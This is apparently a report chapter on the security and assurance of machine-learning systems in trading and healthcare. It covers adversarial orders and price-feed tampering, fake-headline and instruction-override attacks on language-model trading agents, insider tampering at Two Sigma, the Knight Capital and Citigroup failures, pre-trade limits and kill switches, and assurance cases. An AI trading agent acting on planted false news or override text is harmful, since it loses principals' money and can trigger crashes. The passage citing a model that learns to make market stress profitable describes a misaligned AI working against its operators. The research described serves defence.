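*False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025) describes how the S&P 500 rose by more than 7% on the report, then lost nearly all of the gain when the White House denied it. The confusion lasted less than half an hour, according to AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025). The headlines triggered high-frequency trading, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, cited in Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, though people watching television heard the same claim.

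A program that counted sources would have found several, all repeating the same claim. Ignoring such headlines would also have been a mistake, because two days later Trump announced a real 90-day delay of some tariffs for every country except China (Czopek, 2025, *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*).

### Attacks on models that predict prices

Goldblum and colleagues studied whether a computer could find misleading orders. They used Nasdaq order books from September and October 2019 for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Their models used one minute of data to predict whether the average price in the book would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34–37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

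In the first experiment, the attacker knew both the model and the future prices. For Ford, added orders worth about $24,000 on average, or 0.4% of the shares in the book, lowered one neural network's accuracy from 37% to 7%. Random orders worth over $2 million lowered it by only three percentage points. Models for Nvidia were much harder to mislead, because its shares cost more and traded in lower volume. The researchers call an attacker with this much knowledge entirely unrealistic, but they recommend the method for finding a model's weaknesses before a firm uses it. In a second experiment, the attacker had to choose the orders in advance and did not know the victim's model. Orders equal to about 1% of the book changed 12–40% of the correct predictions for Ford to the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

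The simulated attacks cost less than a dollar on average, because prices rose about as often as they fell after the attacker's orders led to trades. Real orders would probably cost more, because the researchers added theirs to recorded data, where no other trader could react to them. In a live market, a buy order is most likely to find a seller when the price is about to fall. At $9 a share, $24,000 buys about 2,700 Ford shares, so a one-cent fall would cost the attacker about $27. To recover such losses, the attacker would need the victim's trades to move the price, and a position large enough to profit from the move. The researchers measured how the attacks changed predictions, but did not measure profits. Coscia's case shows that misleading orders are a real threat, but it is still unclear whether an attack designed for an unknown model would be profitable. Miot (2021) also found in *Adversarial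 trading* that such orders can harm some traders, but that result also came from a simulation.

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) studied an attacker who controls the price feed, for instance through a dishonest broker, and so does not need to place orders. The data were one-minute prices of large US companies from September 2017 to February 2018. Three neural networks correctly predicted whether the price would rise or fall over the next five minutes about two-thirds of the time. When the researchers changed the prices by about 0.02%, in a pattern calculated beforehand, the networks predicted a rise in more than 92% of cases, although only half of the cases were real rises. Random changes of the same size had little effect on how often the networks predicted a rise.

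A pattern designed for one network worked almost as well on the other two, partly because all three prepared the data in the same way. Models in commercial use may respond differently, because these networks were unusually accurate. Goldblum and colleagues say that profitable models are typically only a few percentage points better than simple baselines. This attacker doesn't risk losing money on fake orders, but first has to break into the feed or corrupt the broker.

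### Language models and invented news

Attackers can also target programs that read text. In experiments reported in IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, changing a word or two in a quoted tweet misled models that predict share prices. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered headlines in ways human readers would not see. According to Wang and Saxena, one day of such headlines lowered a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points.

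Wang and Saxena assume in their experiments that the attacker can only post in public and that the trading program reads the post. They tested a program based on GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, on 15 US shares. Invented information changed the program's decision in 62% of runs, while text meant to override its instructions did so in 14%. The program is supposed to act on news, so a false report can mislead it without making it break any rule. Two short reports of wrongdoing by company executives changed the decision for all 15 shares.

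More capable models were not reliably safer. On five of the strongest attacks, GPT-4o changed its decision in 44% of cases and GPT-5, a later model that reasons before it answers, in 45%. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), three newer models sold their whole position after a fake headline. They did the same after the fake press release that had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 programs that behaved like these models, one fake headline caused a crash in every run because all the programs sold everything at almost the same time. Real traders differ more from one another, so this result shows a risk but does not predict how a real market would react.

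A firm's tests can miss a trading program's weakness to false news if they label the false reports as adversarial. *Fake News, Real Crashes* describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, which ignored every invented report labelled as adversarial but changed its decision in 46% of cases when the same reports appeared as ordinary headlines. The researchers used only three stocks and chose reports that had worked well on another model, so the rate may not apply more widely.

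Profits are also an unreliable way to detect manipulation. In a two-month backtest on six shares, a $10,000 account ended with $1,309 more on average after repeated false good news than after honest news, mostly because one share rose strongly.

### Tampering from inside: Two Sigma

A firm's own staff can change what a trading program does without touching the market data. According to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*, staff at Two Sigma, a hedge fund company that manages more than $60 billion, could alter some live trading models without approval. They could read and change a database that held the models' parameters, or internal numbers.

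In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a settlement with Two Sigma, which neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. The SEC found that employees had recognised weaknesses in some models by March 2019, but the firm had failed to address them reasonably. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also covered a separate breach of a whistleblower protection rule, and had already repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. Carlton Fields' *Builder of investment models deviates from blueprint* reports that one employee made dozens of unauthorised changes between 2021 and 2023, affecting 14 live models. Some clients lost about $165 million, while others made unintended gains of more than $400 million.

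The SEC later alleged that the employee, Jian Wu, had secretly manipulated at least 14 models that he had created or helped to create, according to its *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). Prosecutors say he wanted the models to appear more profitable than they were so that he would earn millions more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC criminal actions have not gone away* (2025) reports that the indictment contains one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. In September 2025 Wu was a fugitive, and the charges were still unproven.

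The clients' unintended gains were larger than their losses, so a rule triggered only by a fall in the firm's total profit could have missed the changes.

### What the defences cost

Cross-checking works only if the sources are independent. For prices, Nehemya and colleagues suggest comparing data from several brokers and filtering out mismatches, but the trader then has to pay for several feeds, and small differences in timing cause false mismatches. Of the other defences they tried, one detector missed the altered prices and another raised too many false alarms, even though both had the unrealistic advantage of knowing the attack. Training a network on altered prices reduced the attacker's success rate from over 90% to about 70%, but also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary data from almost 70% to just under 60%.

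To check a news report, the program can look for the original source, such as a company's official filing. None of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed both checked where a report came from and compared it with other sources. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, they tested a system in which three language-model analysts gave their views and another model combined them before the trading decision. This reduced the proportion of decisions changed by fake news from 75% to 9% across eight stocks. When the analysts debated instead, the proportion was 74%. The researchers tested the first arrangement for missed trades only with ordinary news, so it might also ignore a genuine emergency.

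A delay gives others time to expose a false report, but it costs much of the profit from true ones. Suppose a program that trades at once gains 1% on a true report and loses 3% on a false one. If it waits ten minutes, it gains only 0.2% on a true report but avoids the false ones. With f as the share of reports that are false, waiting is better on average when

0.2 · (1 − f) > 1 · (1 − f) − 3 · f

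which means that f must exceed about 21%. Few firms would choose to wait on these terms. The fixed delay may also be too short, since the confusion in April 2025 lasted longer than ten minutes.

The firm can instead limit how much any one signal may change its position. If the program may hold €10 million of a share but may buy only €1 million because of one unconfirmed headline, a 3% loss costs €30,000 instead of €300,000. The firm also gives up nine-tenths of its early profit when the headline is true. Similarly, it can give less weight to open orders in the order book than to completed trades, which are more expensive to fake. But completed trades arrive later, so the program reacts more slowly to real changes in supply and demand. Limits on orders add further protection.

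None of these checks would stop an employee who can edit the model. The firm needs to restrict who can change it, require a second person's approval and keep a log that neither of them can alter. Each night it can also run the approved version on the day's stored inputs and compare the predictions with those of the live model. These controls slow down improvements to the models but not trading. A firm that retrains every night cannot have a person approve every new parameter. It can instead have someone approve the training program and data, and use software to verify that the new parameters came from them.

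## Limits, shutdown and supervision of live trading

A trading firm that has tested its model and checks its data must still assume that the program will one day send orders it should not. The forecast may be wrong, the software that turns forecasts into orders may have a fault, or someone may type a wrong number. The program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices, and the firm has to pay for every share it buys. Firms therefore check orders against simple limits before they reach the exchange. Checking an order's value against a limit only requires comparing two numbers, so engineers can test the check thoroughly, and it works the same way whether the forecast is good or bad.

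Failures at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 show what can happen when such limits are missing. Knight ran old, conventional code by mistake, and a Citigroup trader typed a number into the wrong field. Machine learning caused neither failure, but both are relevant to learned models because a check at the last step before the exchange works regardless of what produced the order.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

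The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's order router failed. Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges.

The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop by itself. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician did not install the code on one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

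From 8:01 am on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began to process customers' orders with the old function. The router sent millions of child orders for 212 parent orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. The eventual loss was more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the error.

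Staff first tried to repair the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but this made things worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, and the router stayed connected to the market while staff looked for the cause.

Several simple controls could have limited the damage. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not block further orders. The screen that showed the growing positions did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy.

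Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It later paid a $12 million penalty, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the US market access rule.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

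The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes an error by a trader in Citigroup's London business on a bank holiday morning. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

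The trader checked the total, but the price feed for that field was not working, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that the system allowed traders to override.

Blocks that traders could not override stopped $248 billion of the orders. The other $196 billion went to a system that spreads sales over the day, and further controls there rejected or suspended most of those orders. At 9:07 the trader noticed a strange position on a risk screen, and at 9:10 cancelled the remaining orders. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

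The main missing control was a fixed limit on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that such a limit would have prevented the incident. The London system had a warning for baskets above $100 million, but without the price feed it could not show the basket's value. If the data needed to apply a limit are missing, the system should block the order until someone has checked the order.

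Another control, which suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by 15%, had become too loose. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. Limits, like models, can therefore go out of date after a regime change.

The teams that should have caught the error failed to do so. One was covering for absent colleagues and did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, adds in its *Final Notice* (2024) that another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately instead of following an order through all of them. The PRA fined the firm £33.9 million,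 and the FCA fined it £27.8 million.

### The controls that EU law requires

Firms in the EU that trade by algorithm must follow *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. It lists five pre-trade controls but leaves the thresholds to each firm. The last column of the table gives invented limits for a share that costs €50.

| Control | What it blocks | Example |
|---|---|---|
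| Price collar | Orders priced too far from the market | More than 5% from the last price |
| Maximum order value | Orders worth too much | More than €500,000 |
| Maximum order volume | Orders for too many shares | More than 20,000 shares |
| Message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | More than 100 messages a second |
| Throttle on repeated execution | A strategy that keeps repeating itself | Off after 50 repetitions, until a designated person switches it on again |

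The limits on value and volume catch different errors. If a faulty feed shows a price of €5 instead of €50, an order for 50,000 shares appears to be worth €250,000 and passes the value limit, although it would cost €2.5 million. Because the volume limit does not use the price, it still blocks the order.

The throttle is the listed control best suited to Knight's failure, in which each order looked ordinary and only the repetition was wrong. A price collar would have done little until Knight's own trades had moved prices a long way.

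RTS 6 also requires limits on market and credit risk that reflect the firm's capital, and each order has to count towards the pre-trade limits as soon as the firm sends it. If only completed trades counted, a program could send 100 orders of €50,000 before the first confirmation came back, and the firm might already have committed €5 million while its recorded position was still zero.

### Hard and soft blocks

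A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block warns the trader, who can still proceed. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, explains in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that RTS 6 makes hard blocks compulsory and strongly recommends soft ones at lower thresholds. A limit that a trader can get round by splitting the order into smaller pieces does not count as a hard block.

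Soft blocks are useful because an unusual order is sometimes right, but they work only if traders read the warnings. ESMA recommends making traders take an active step before continuing, such as re-entering the order's details. At Citigroup, the trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click, and having to retype the value might have exposed the mistake.

RTS 6 allows a firm to override a hard block for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk management function verifies it and a designated person authorises it.

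Citigroup's hard block for a single share was $2 billion, far too high to catch most errors, and the firm cut it to $250 million three days after the incident. But a very low limit may prevent a firm from selling during a real crash, so the thresholds are a compromise. ESMA expects firms to record how often each limit triggers and to use these figures when reviewing the thresholds.

### Why limits must cover the whole order

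Trading programs usually split a large order into slices to avoid moving the price. Suppose a firm limits each slice to €500,000, and its program wants to buy €1 million of a share in slices of €50,000. The correct number of slices is 20. Two different faults would pass the limit on slices:

- An error in the units turns the parent order into €100 million. The program sends 2,000 slices of €50,000, each well below the limit. A limit of €2 million on the parent order would block all of them.
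- The parent order is correct, but the program fails to stop after 20 slices. The parent order passes its own limit and so does every slice. Only a running total can catch the fault, by blocking the 21st slice because the first 20 already add up to €1 million.

The unit error resembles Citigroup's mistake, and the endless slicing resembles Knight's. ESMA therefore expects limits on parent orders, child orders and the cumulative total of child orders. Separate software next to the exchange connection should keep the running total, because if the router counts its own orders, a fault in the router can disable the count, as it did at Knight.

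### Retraining and small changes that add up

RTS 6 requires firms to test an algorithm before they first use it and after every substantial update, but it does not mention machine learning. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA says it would be good practice to consider new tests after certain changes, including retraining a machine learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

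Suppose a firm retrains its model every night and automatically approves the new version if its positions are no more than 1% larger than the previous night's. After 50 nights, the positions could be 64% larger (1.01^50 = 1.64), even though every update passed. The firm should compare each new version with the last one it fully tested. Like a clinical change control plan, its procedure could set in advance how much the model may change before it needs another full test.

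Under RTS 6, a firm must test at least once a year whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. After a calm half-year this test may be too weak, because a crash can produce more than twice the traffic of an ordinary busy day. A firm could add a test based on the busiest day it has on record.

The rules in RTS 6, including the test at twice the peak, are binding, but the briefing is not. ESMA's announcement (2026) describes the briefing as a tool for making national supervision more consistent. The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for now, because it does not classify algorithmic trading as a high-risk use of AI. ESMA nevertheless wants firms to consider the risks of signals from neural networks and generative AI when they design their pre-trade controls.

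### The US market access rule

In the United States, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which requires risk controls at brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. A hedge fund's orders through a broker must therefore pass the broker's limits, whatever kind of model the fund uses.

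The rule requires controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or the whole firm, and orders that look erroneous because of their price, size or duplication. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The firm had never considered a router malfunction in its reviews.

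| | EU (RTS 6) | US (Rule 15c3-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Firms that trade by algorithm, and those that give clients direct access | Brokers and dealers with market access |
| Pre-trade controls | Five named types, plus limits based on capital | Credit and capital limits, and blocks on erroneous orders |
| Emergency stop | The firm must be able to cancel all open orders immediately | Not listed separately, but controls must manage the risks of market access |
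| Annual check | Validation report approved by senior management | Review and certification by the chief executive |

The EU's list is easier to check than the US standard, which leaves more to judgement. Both are enforceable, unlike the US banking guidance SR 26-2. Both apply to the orders a model produces but set no requirement for the quality of its forecasts.

### Watching losses, slippage and forecast errors

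Pre-trade controls stop orders that are clearly wrong. But a model that has gradually stopped working sends orders of normal size at normal prices, so the firm has to detect the problem from its trading results.

Losses matter more than any other result, and a firm can set a loss limit at which the program stops opening positions. It takes a long time to tell from losses whether a strategy still works, so the firm also needs to watch slippage and forecast errors.

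Slippage is the difference between the price a program expected and the price it got. If the program decides to buy at €50.00 and pays €50.03, the slippage is 0.06%. Slippage can rise because other traders have learned to anticipate the program's orders, or because fewer people are willing to trade. Suppose it normally averages 0.02% with a standard deviation of 0.10%. Over 400 independent trades, the average has a standard error of 0.005%, so a rise to 0.04% would be four standard errors above normal. A program that trades often could detect this within a day, although trades made at the same time are not fully independent.

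Forecast errors show whether the model itself has got worse. A model that predicts the next ten seconds provides thousands of them a day.

RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. At Knight's average speed, about 735,000 shares could trade in that time. Monitoring therefore cannot replace limits that block orders before they leave the firm.

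### Intervals that adapt to volatility

A firm can also use its model to predict a range of likely returns and reduce its positions when the range widens. Conformal prediction, a common method for calculating this range, makes it wide enough to have covered, for example, 90% of the model's past errors. The usual guarantee that the range will cover new returns at about the same rate assumes that new errors resemble old ones, which is false when volatility jumps.

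Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the interval after every outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t)

Here α is the long-run share of misses the firm accepts, such as 10%. On day t, the interval covers a share 1 − α_t of past errors. If the actual return falls outside the interval, err_t is 1; otherwise it is 0. The method reacts more or less strongly depending on γ. A miss lowers α_t and widens the next interval, while a hit narrows it slightly.

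Suppose the model's past errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, which suddenly triples to 3%. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, three days might look like this:

| Day | α_t | Interval around the forecast | True chance of a hit | Actual error | Next α_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ±1.64% | 42% | 4.0% (miss) | 0.100 + 0.05 · (0.1 − 1) = 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | ±1.92% | 48% | 2.5% (miss) | 0.055 + 0.05 · (0.1 − 1) = 0.010 |
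| 3 | 0.010 | ±2.58% | 61% | 2.2% (hit) | 0.010 + 0.05 · (0.1 − 0) = 0.015 |

The example keeps the set of past errors fixed. In practice the new, larger errors would join it and widen the intervals further.

Over a long period, the method still misses at close to the intended rate. Gibbs and Candès proved that after T forecasts, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γ · T). In the example this bound is 19/T, so after 1,000 forecasts the share of misses must lie between 8.1% and 11.9%, however the market behaves. But the bound applies only to the period as a whole, and on each of the three days after the jump the chance of a hit was far below 90%.

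The guarantee also relies on intervals that are sometimes useless. If day 3 had been another miss, α_t would have fallen to −0.035, and the next interval would have included every possible return. A firm can treat such an interval as a signal to stop opening positions. A larger γ makes the method react faster, but the intervals vary more in calm markets. With γ = 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès used in tests on share volatility, the limit after 1,000 forecasts is 18 percentage points, which is a much weaker guarantee.

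Suppose the firm chooses its position so that a move to the edge of the interval costs €100,000. With a forecast near zero, it can hold about €6.1 million on day 1 and €3.9 million on day 3. The 4% error on day 1 could still cost it about €243,000. If it cannot afford that loss, it also needs a fixed position limit.

### Shutting down a trading program

RTS 6 requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. The firm must also have arrangements for managing the positions it still holds, and be able to shut down without disrupting the market. A shutdown could follow this order:

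1. Block new orders, except those that a designated person sends to reduce risk.
2. Cancel all open orders and confirm with each exchange that they are gone.
3. Compare the firm's own record of its positions with those of its exchanges and brokers.
4. Hedge the largest risks, for instance by selling index futures against a portfolio of shares.
5. Sell or buy back the remaining positions at a pace the market can absorb.

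The third step matters because the firm's own record may be wrong. On the morning of Knight's failure, staff could not quickly tell where the positions in one account came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Hedging would also have removed only part of the risk. Knight's long and short positions differed by $350 million, so a general rise or fall in the market would have had a fairly small effect. But Knight had positions in 154 companies, and its own orders had distorted many of their share prices.

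The firm should decide in advance who may start a shutdown and under what conditions. Disconnecting first and looking for the cause afterwards is usually safer. If Knight's orders had flowed at a constant rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have left it with about a ninth of the positions it ended up with. A firm can rehearse a shutdown by introducing a fault in a test environment and measuring how long staff take to disconnect.

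### When many firms stop together

A shutdown that protects one firm can harm the market if many firms do the same. The square-root estimate of price impact gives a rough idea of the effect. For a share with 2% daily volatility, selling a tenth of the daily volume lowers the price by 2% · √0.1, or about 0.6%. This is the fall each firm would have found by testing its own shutdown. If ten firms each sell that amount at once, the estimate rises to 2%. If market makers also withdraw and normal volume falls by three-quarters, it rises to 4%.

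In the US flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices fell and recovered sharply within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator, found that many automated systems paused after the sudden fall in prices. Some firms then returned cautiously or withdrew altogether, so few buyers remained. The exchange halted trading in a major index future for five seconds, which helped its price recover. An exchange's halt stops everyone at once and gives buyers time to return, whereas when firms shut down separately, the remaining traders have fewer others to trade with.

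Central banks are concerned that AI could make such common behaviour more likely. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models or data could take similar positions and then react to a shock in the same way, amplifying it. It added that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The committee described these as risks that could grow, not as a crisis AI had already caused, and acknowledged that AI could also help markets process information more efficiently.

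An experiment from the US Federal Reserve system provides a counter-argument. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) gave language models a trading task previously used to study herding in people. The models relied more on private information and followed other traders less than people did. Advice from such models could therefore reduce bubbles that arise when investors copy one another. In some variants, however, models instructed to maximise profit did follow the herd.

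This result addresses only one cause of common behaviour. Traders can also act alike without watching each other, as the programs in Wang and Saxena's simulated market did when they all sold after one false headline. Real firms have a reason to differ, because a strategy earns less when everyone uses it, but that incentive did not stop funds from losing money together in August 2007.

Risk limits can make firms act alike. If many firms shrink their positions when volatility rises, a jump in volatility makes them all sell at once, even if their forecasts are unrelated. Looser limits would reduce this selling but leave each firm more exposed to its own errors. A firm can ease this trade-off by holding smaller positions relative to its capital, so that it can stop buying without having to sell immediately. It can also test its shutdown plan on the assumption that trading volume falls by three-quarters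 and other firms are selling the same shares.

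## Building an assurance case and judging it

The people who approve a system are often not the ones who tested it. A hospital board, regulator or risk committee has to judge whether the tests, limits and monitoring plans are enough. An assurance case, which engineers often call a safety case, helps them do this. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and readers can trace each claim to the evidence for it.

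### The four parts of a case

A hospital's case for its sepsis score might contain the following:

- **Claim:** For adults in this hospital's emergency department, version 2 of the score with a threshold of 29 catches at least 60% of septic patients, and at least one alert in five is correct.
- **Argument:** The claim holds if the definition of sepsis picks out the right patients, the silent trial covered the same kinds of patients as ordinary use, the live data match the data in the trial, and the trial used the same muting rule.
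- **Evidence:** The hospital has the results of the silent trial, error rates for each subgroup, a review of patient charts and daily tests of the data feed.
- **Conditions:** The claim lapses if the hospital installs a new version, changes the threshold or starts ordering a lactate test for everyone, or if the control chart for missed cases raises an alarm.

Without the conditions, the hospital could still be citing the case years after its patients or software had changed.

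The claim fails if any of the four parts of the argument is false. If each has a 5% chance of being false and they are independent, the chance that at least one is false is about 19%. A case can therefore be doubtful even if every part looks well supported.

### The six stages of AMLAS

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine learning component. Each of the method's six stages ends with a written argument that links the stage's documents to the overall claim.

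| Stage | What the team must produce | Example for a sepsis score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the component, based on the hazards of the whole system | Warn staff early enough to treat sepsis |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and a check that they are the right ones | 60% sensitivity, even when lactate results are missing |
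| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate datasets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results | Records from every season, with labels that clinicians have checked |
| 4. Model learning | The model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results | The reasons for choosing decision trees |
| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers have not seen, and a log of how the team kept those data separate | A test by another team on a later year's records |
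| 6. Deployment | A log of expected errors, and results from tests of the whole system | A silent trial, and a test of what happens when a data feed fails |

In the third stage, the data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a kidney failure model from the AI company DeepMind. Men made up 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use the model for women too.

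Complete testing is difficult because each additional type of condition multiplies the number of combinations. For a road-sign detector that has to recognise 43 signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. For a surgical robot, 17 tasks, four amounts of blood, four amounts of smoke and five types of anatomy already make 1,360. A team that cannot test them all has to list the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.

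The fifth stage uses data that the testers collect to make the model fail. Developers must not see these data, because they might fix only those examples and leave the general weakness in place.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given, so a team can complete every stage even if those requirements are wrong. Hawkins and colleagues designed the method mainly for models that learn once from labelled examples, and they leave much of the argument about safety in daily operation to other guidance. The method also involves a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a car's emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

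### The AI Clinician

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis in intensive care. The system was a proof of concept from 2018, and its developers did not intend hospitals to use it as it was.

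According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the AI Clinician learned from 17,083 patients in a Boston intensive care database covering 2001 to 2012. For each four-hour period, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and recommends a dose of each treatment. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose the actions that earn the highest total reward. The reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care, and negative otherwise.

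Experts disagree on the correct doses, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that no single blood pressure target suits every patient with sepsis. Festor and colleagues therefore used expert opinion and published research to define four decisions that probably give too little or too much treatment. The table shows how often clinicians made these decisions when a patient was at risk. Blood pressures in the table are averages over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury.

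| Hazard | Patients at risk | Decisions at risk | Share that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No vasopressors and little or no fluid | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| B. The maximum dose of vasopressors | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C. No fluid | Blood pressure of 55 or less, and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 53.8% |
| D. The maximum dose of fluid | Normal blood pressure, but signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

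The safety requirement was to avoid these decisions. The original AI Clinician recommended them less often than clinicians had made them, although the difference for hazard C was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the model with a reward that subtracted 30 points for each unsafe decision, a penalty they found by trial and error.

Clinicians made an unsafe decision in 21,489 of 984,269 cases (2.2%). The original model recommended an unsafe decision in 20,079 cases and the retrained model in 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians. After retraining, the estimated value of the model's recommendations fell from 99.5 to 90, on a scale where the clinicians scored about 0. Festor and colleagues expected a fall because the new reward includes penalties. These estimates come from stored records, and no patient received treatment on the retrained model's advice.

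These counts come from the training data and measure the same four decisions that the penalty discouraged. They show that the penalty changed the model's behaviour, but not that the improvement would carry over to new patients, which the fifth stage of AMLAS is meant to establish. The retrained model still recommended 88% as many unsafe decisions as the clinicians made. Measured values and doses define each hazard, so a simple check outside the model could withhold all of these recommendations.

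The comparison with clinicians is also doubtful, because some clinicians may have had good reasons for decisions counted as unsafe. A few patients with untreated low blood pressure were probably dying, and some patients with bleeding around the brain need high blood pressure. A model that makes fewer "unsafe" decisions may therefore recommend treating some patients whom clinicians were right to leave untreated.

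Festor and colleagues did not measure whether the four decisions led to worse outcomes. They also left out hazards such as giving fluids rapidly to patients with heart failure, and did not test the system on a ward. They call their approach "necessary but not sufficient by itself". *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a later review, finds that most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective. An assurance case for a sepsis warning score could now start from stronger evidence, such as the 2026 study of Epic's version 2.

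### The weakest link for a robot and a trading program

A developer might claim that a surgical robot causes a serious injury in fewer than 1 in 10,000 gallbladder operations, in patients with ordinary anatomy and with a surgeon supervising. The argument could again combine two limits: the controller makes dangerous movements in fewer than 1 in 100 operations, and the runtime monitor misses any of them in fewer than 1 in 100 of those operations.

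The monitor is the weakest part of the case. The monitor that Huang and colleagues tested missed 4.4% of failures on simpler tasks. At that miss rate, the injury rate could be as high as 1 in 2,300 even if the controller and the monitor failed independently. Their independence is doubtful when they share cameras. The developer could strengthen the case by having the surgeon confirm the anatomy before each cut, but would then need evidence that surgeons reject wrong proposals.

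A trading firm can hardly prove that its program will make money next year. It can make a stronger case that the program's daily losses will not exceed a set amount, such as €500,000. If a hard limit keeps the program's position in a share below €10 million, that claim holds as long as the firm can sell before the price falls by 5%.

Engineers can test the position limit thoroughly. The assumption about selling is the weakest part of the case, because a share may open 10% lower after bad news overnight, or many firms may try to sell at once. The firm could reduce the limit to €5 million, so that the loss from even a 10% fall would stay within the claim.

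### How the burden of proof moves

An assurance case can rely on testing before use, protection in operation or monitoring afterwards. Hawkins and colleagues note that a conventional backup component can reduce what developers must demonstrate about the learned component. A person who can catch errors has a similar effect. If a hospital cuts the number of nurses who check patients without waiting for an alert, the sepsis score has to meet a stricter target, even though the software hasn't changed.

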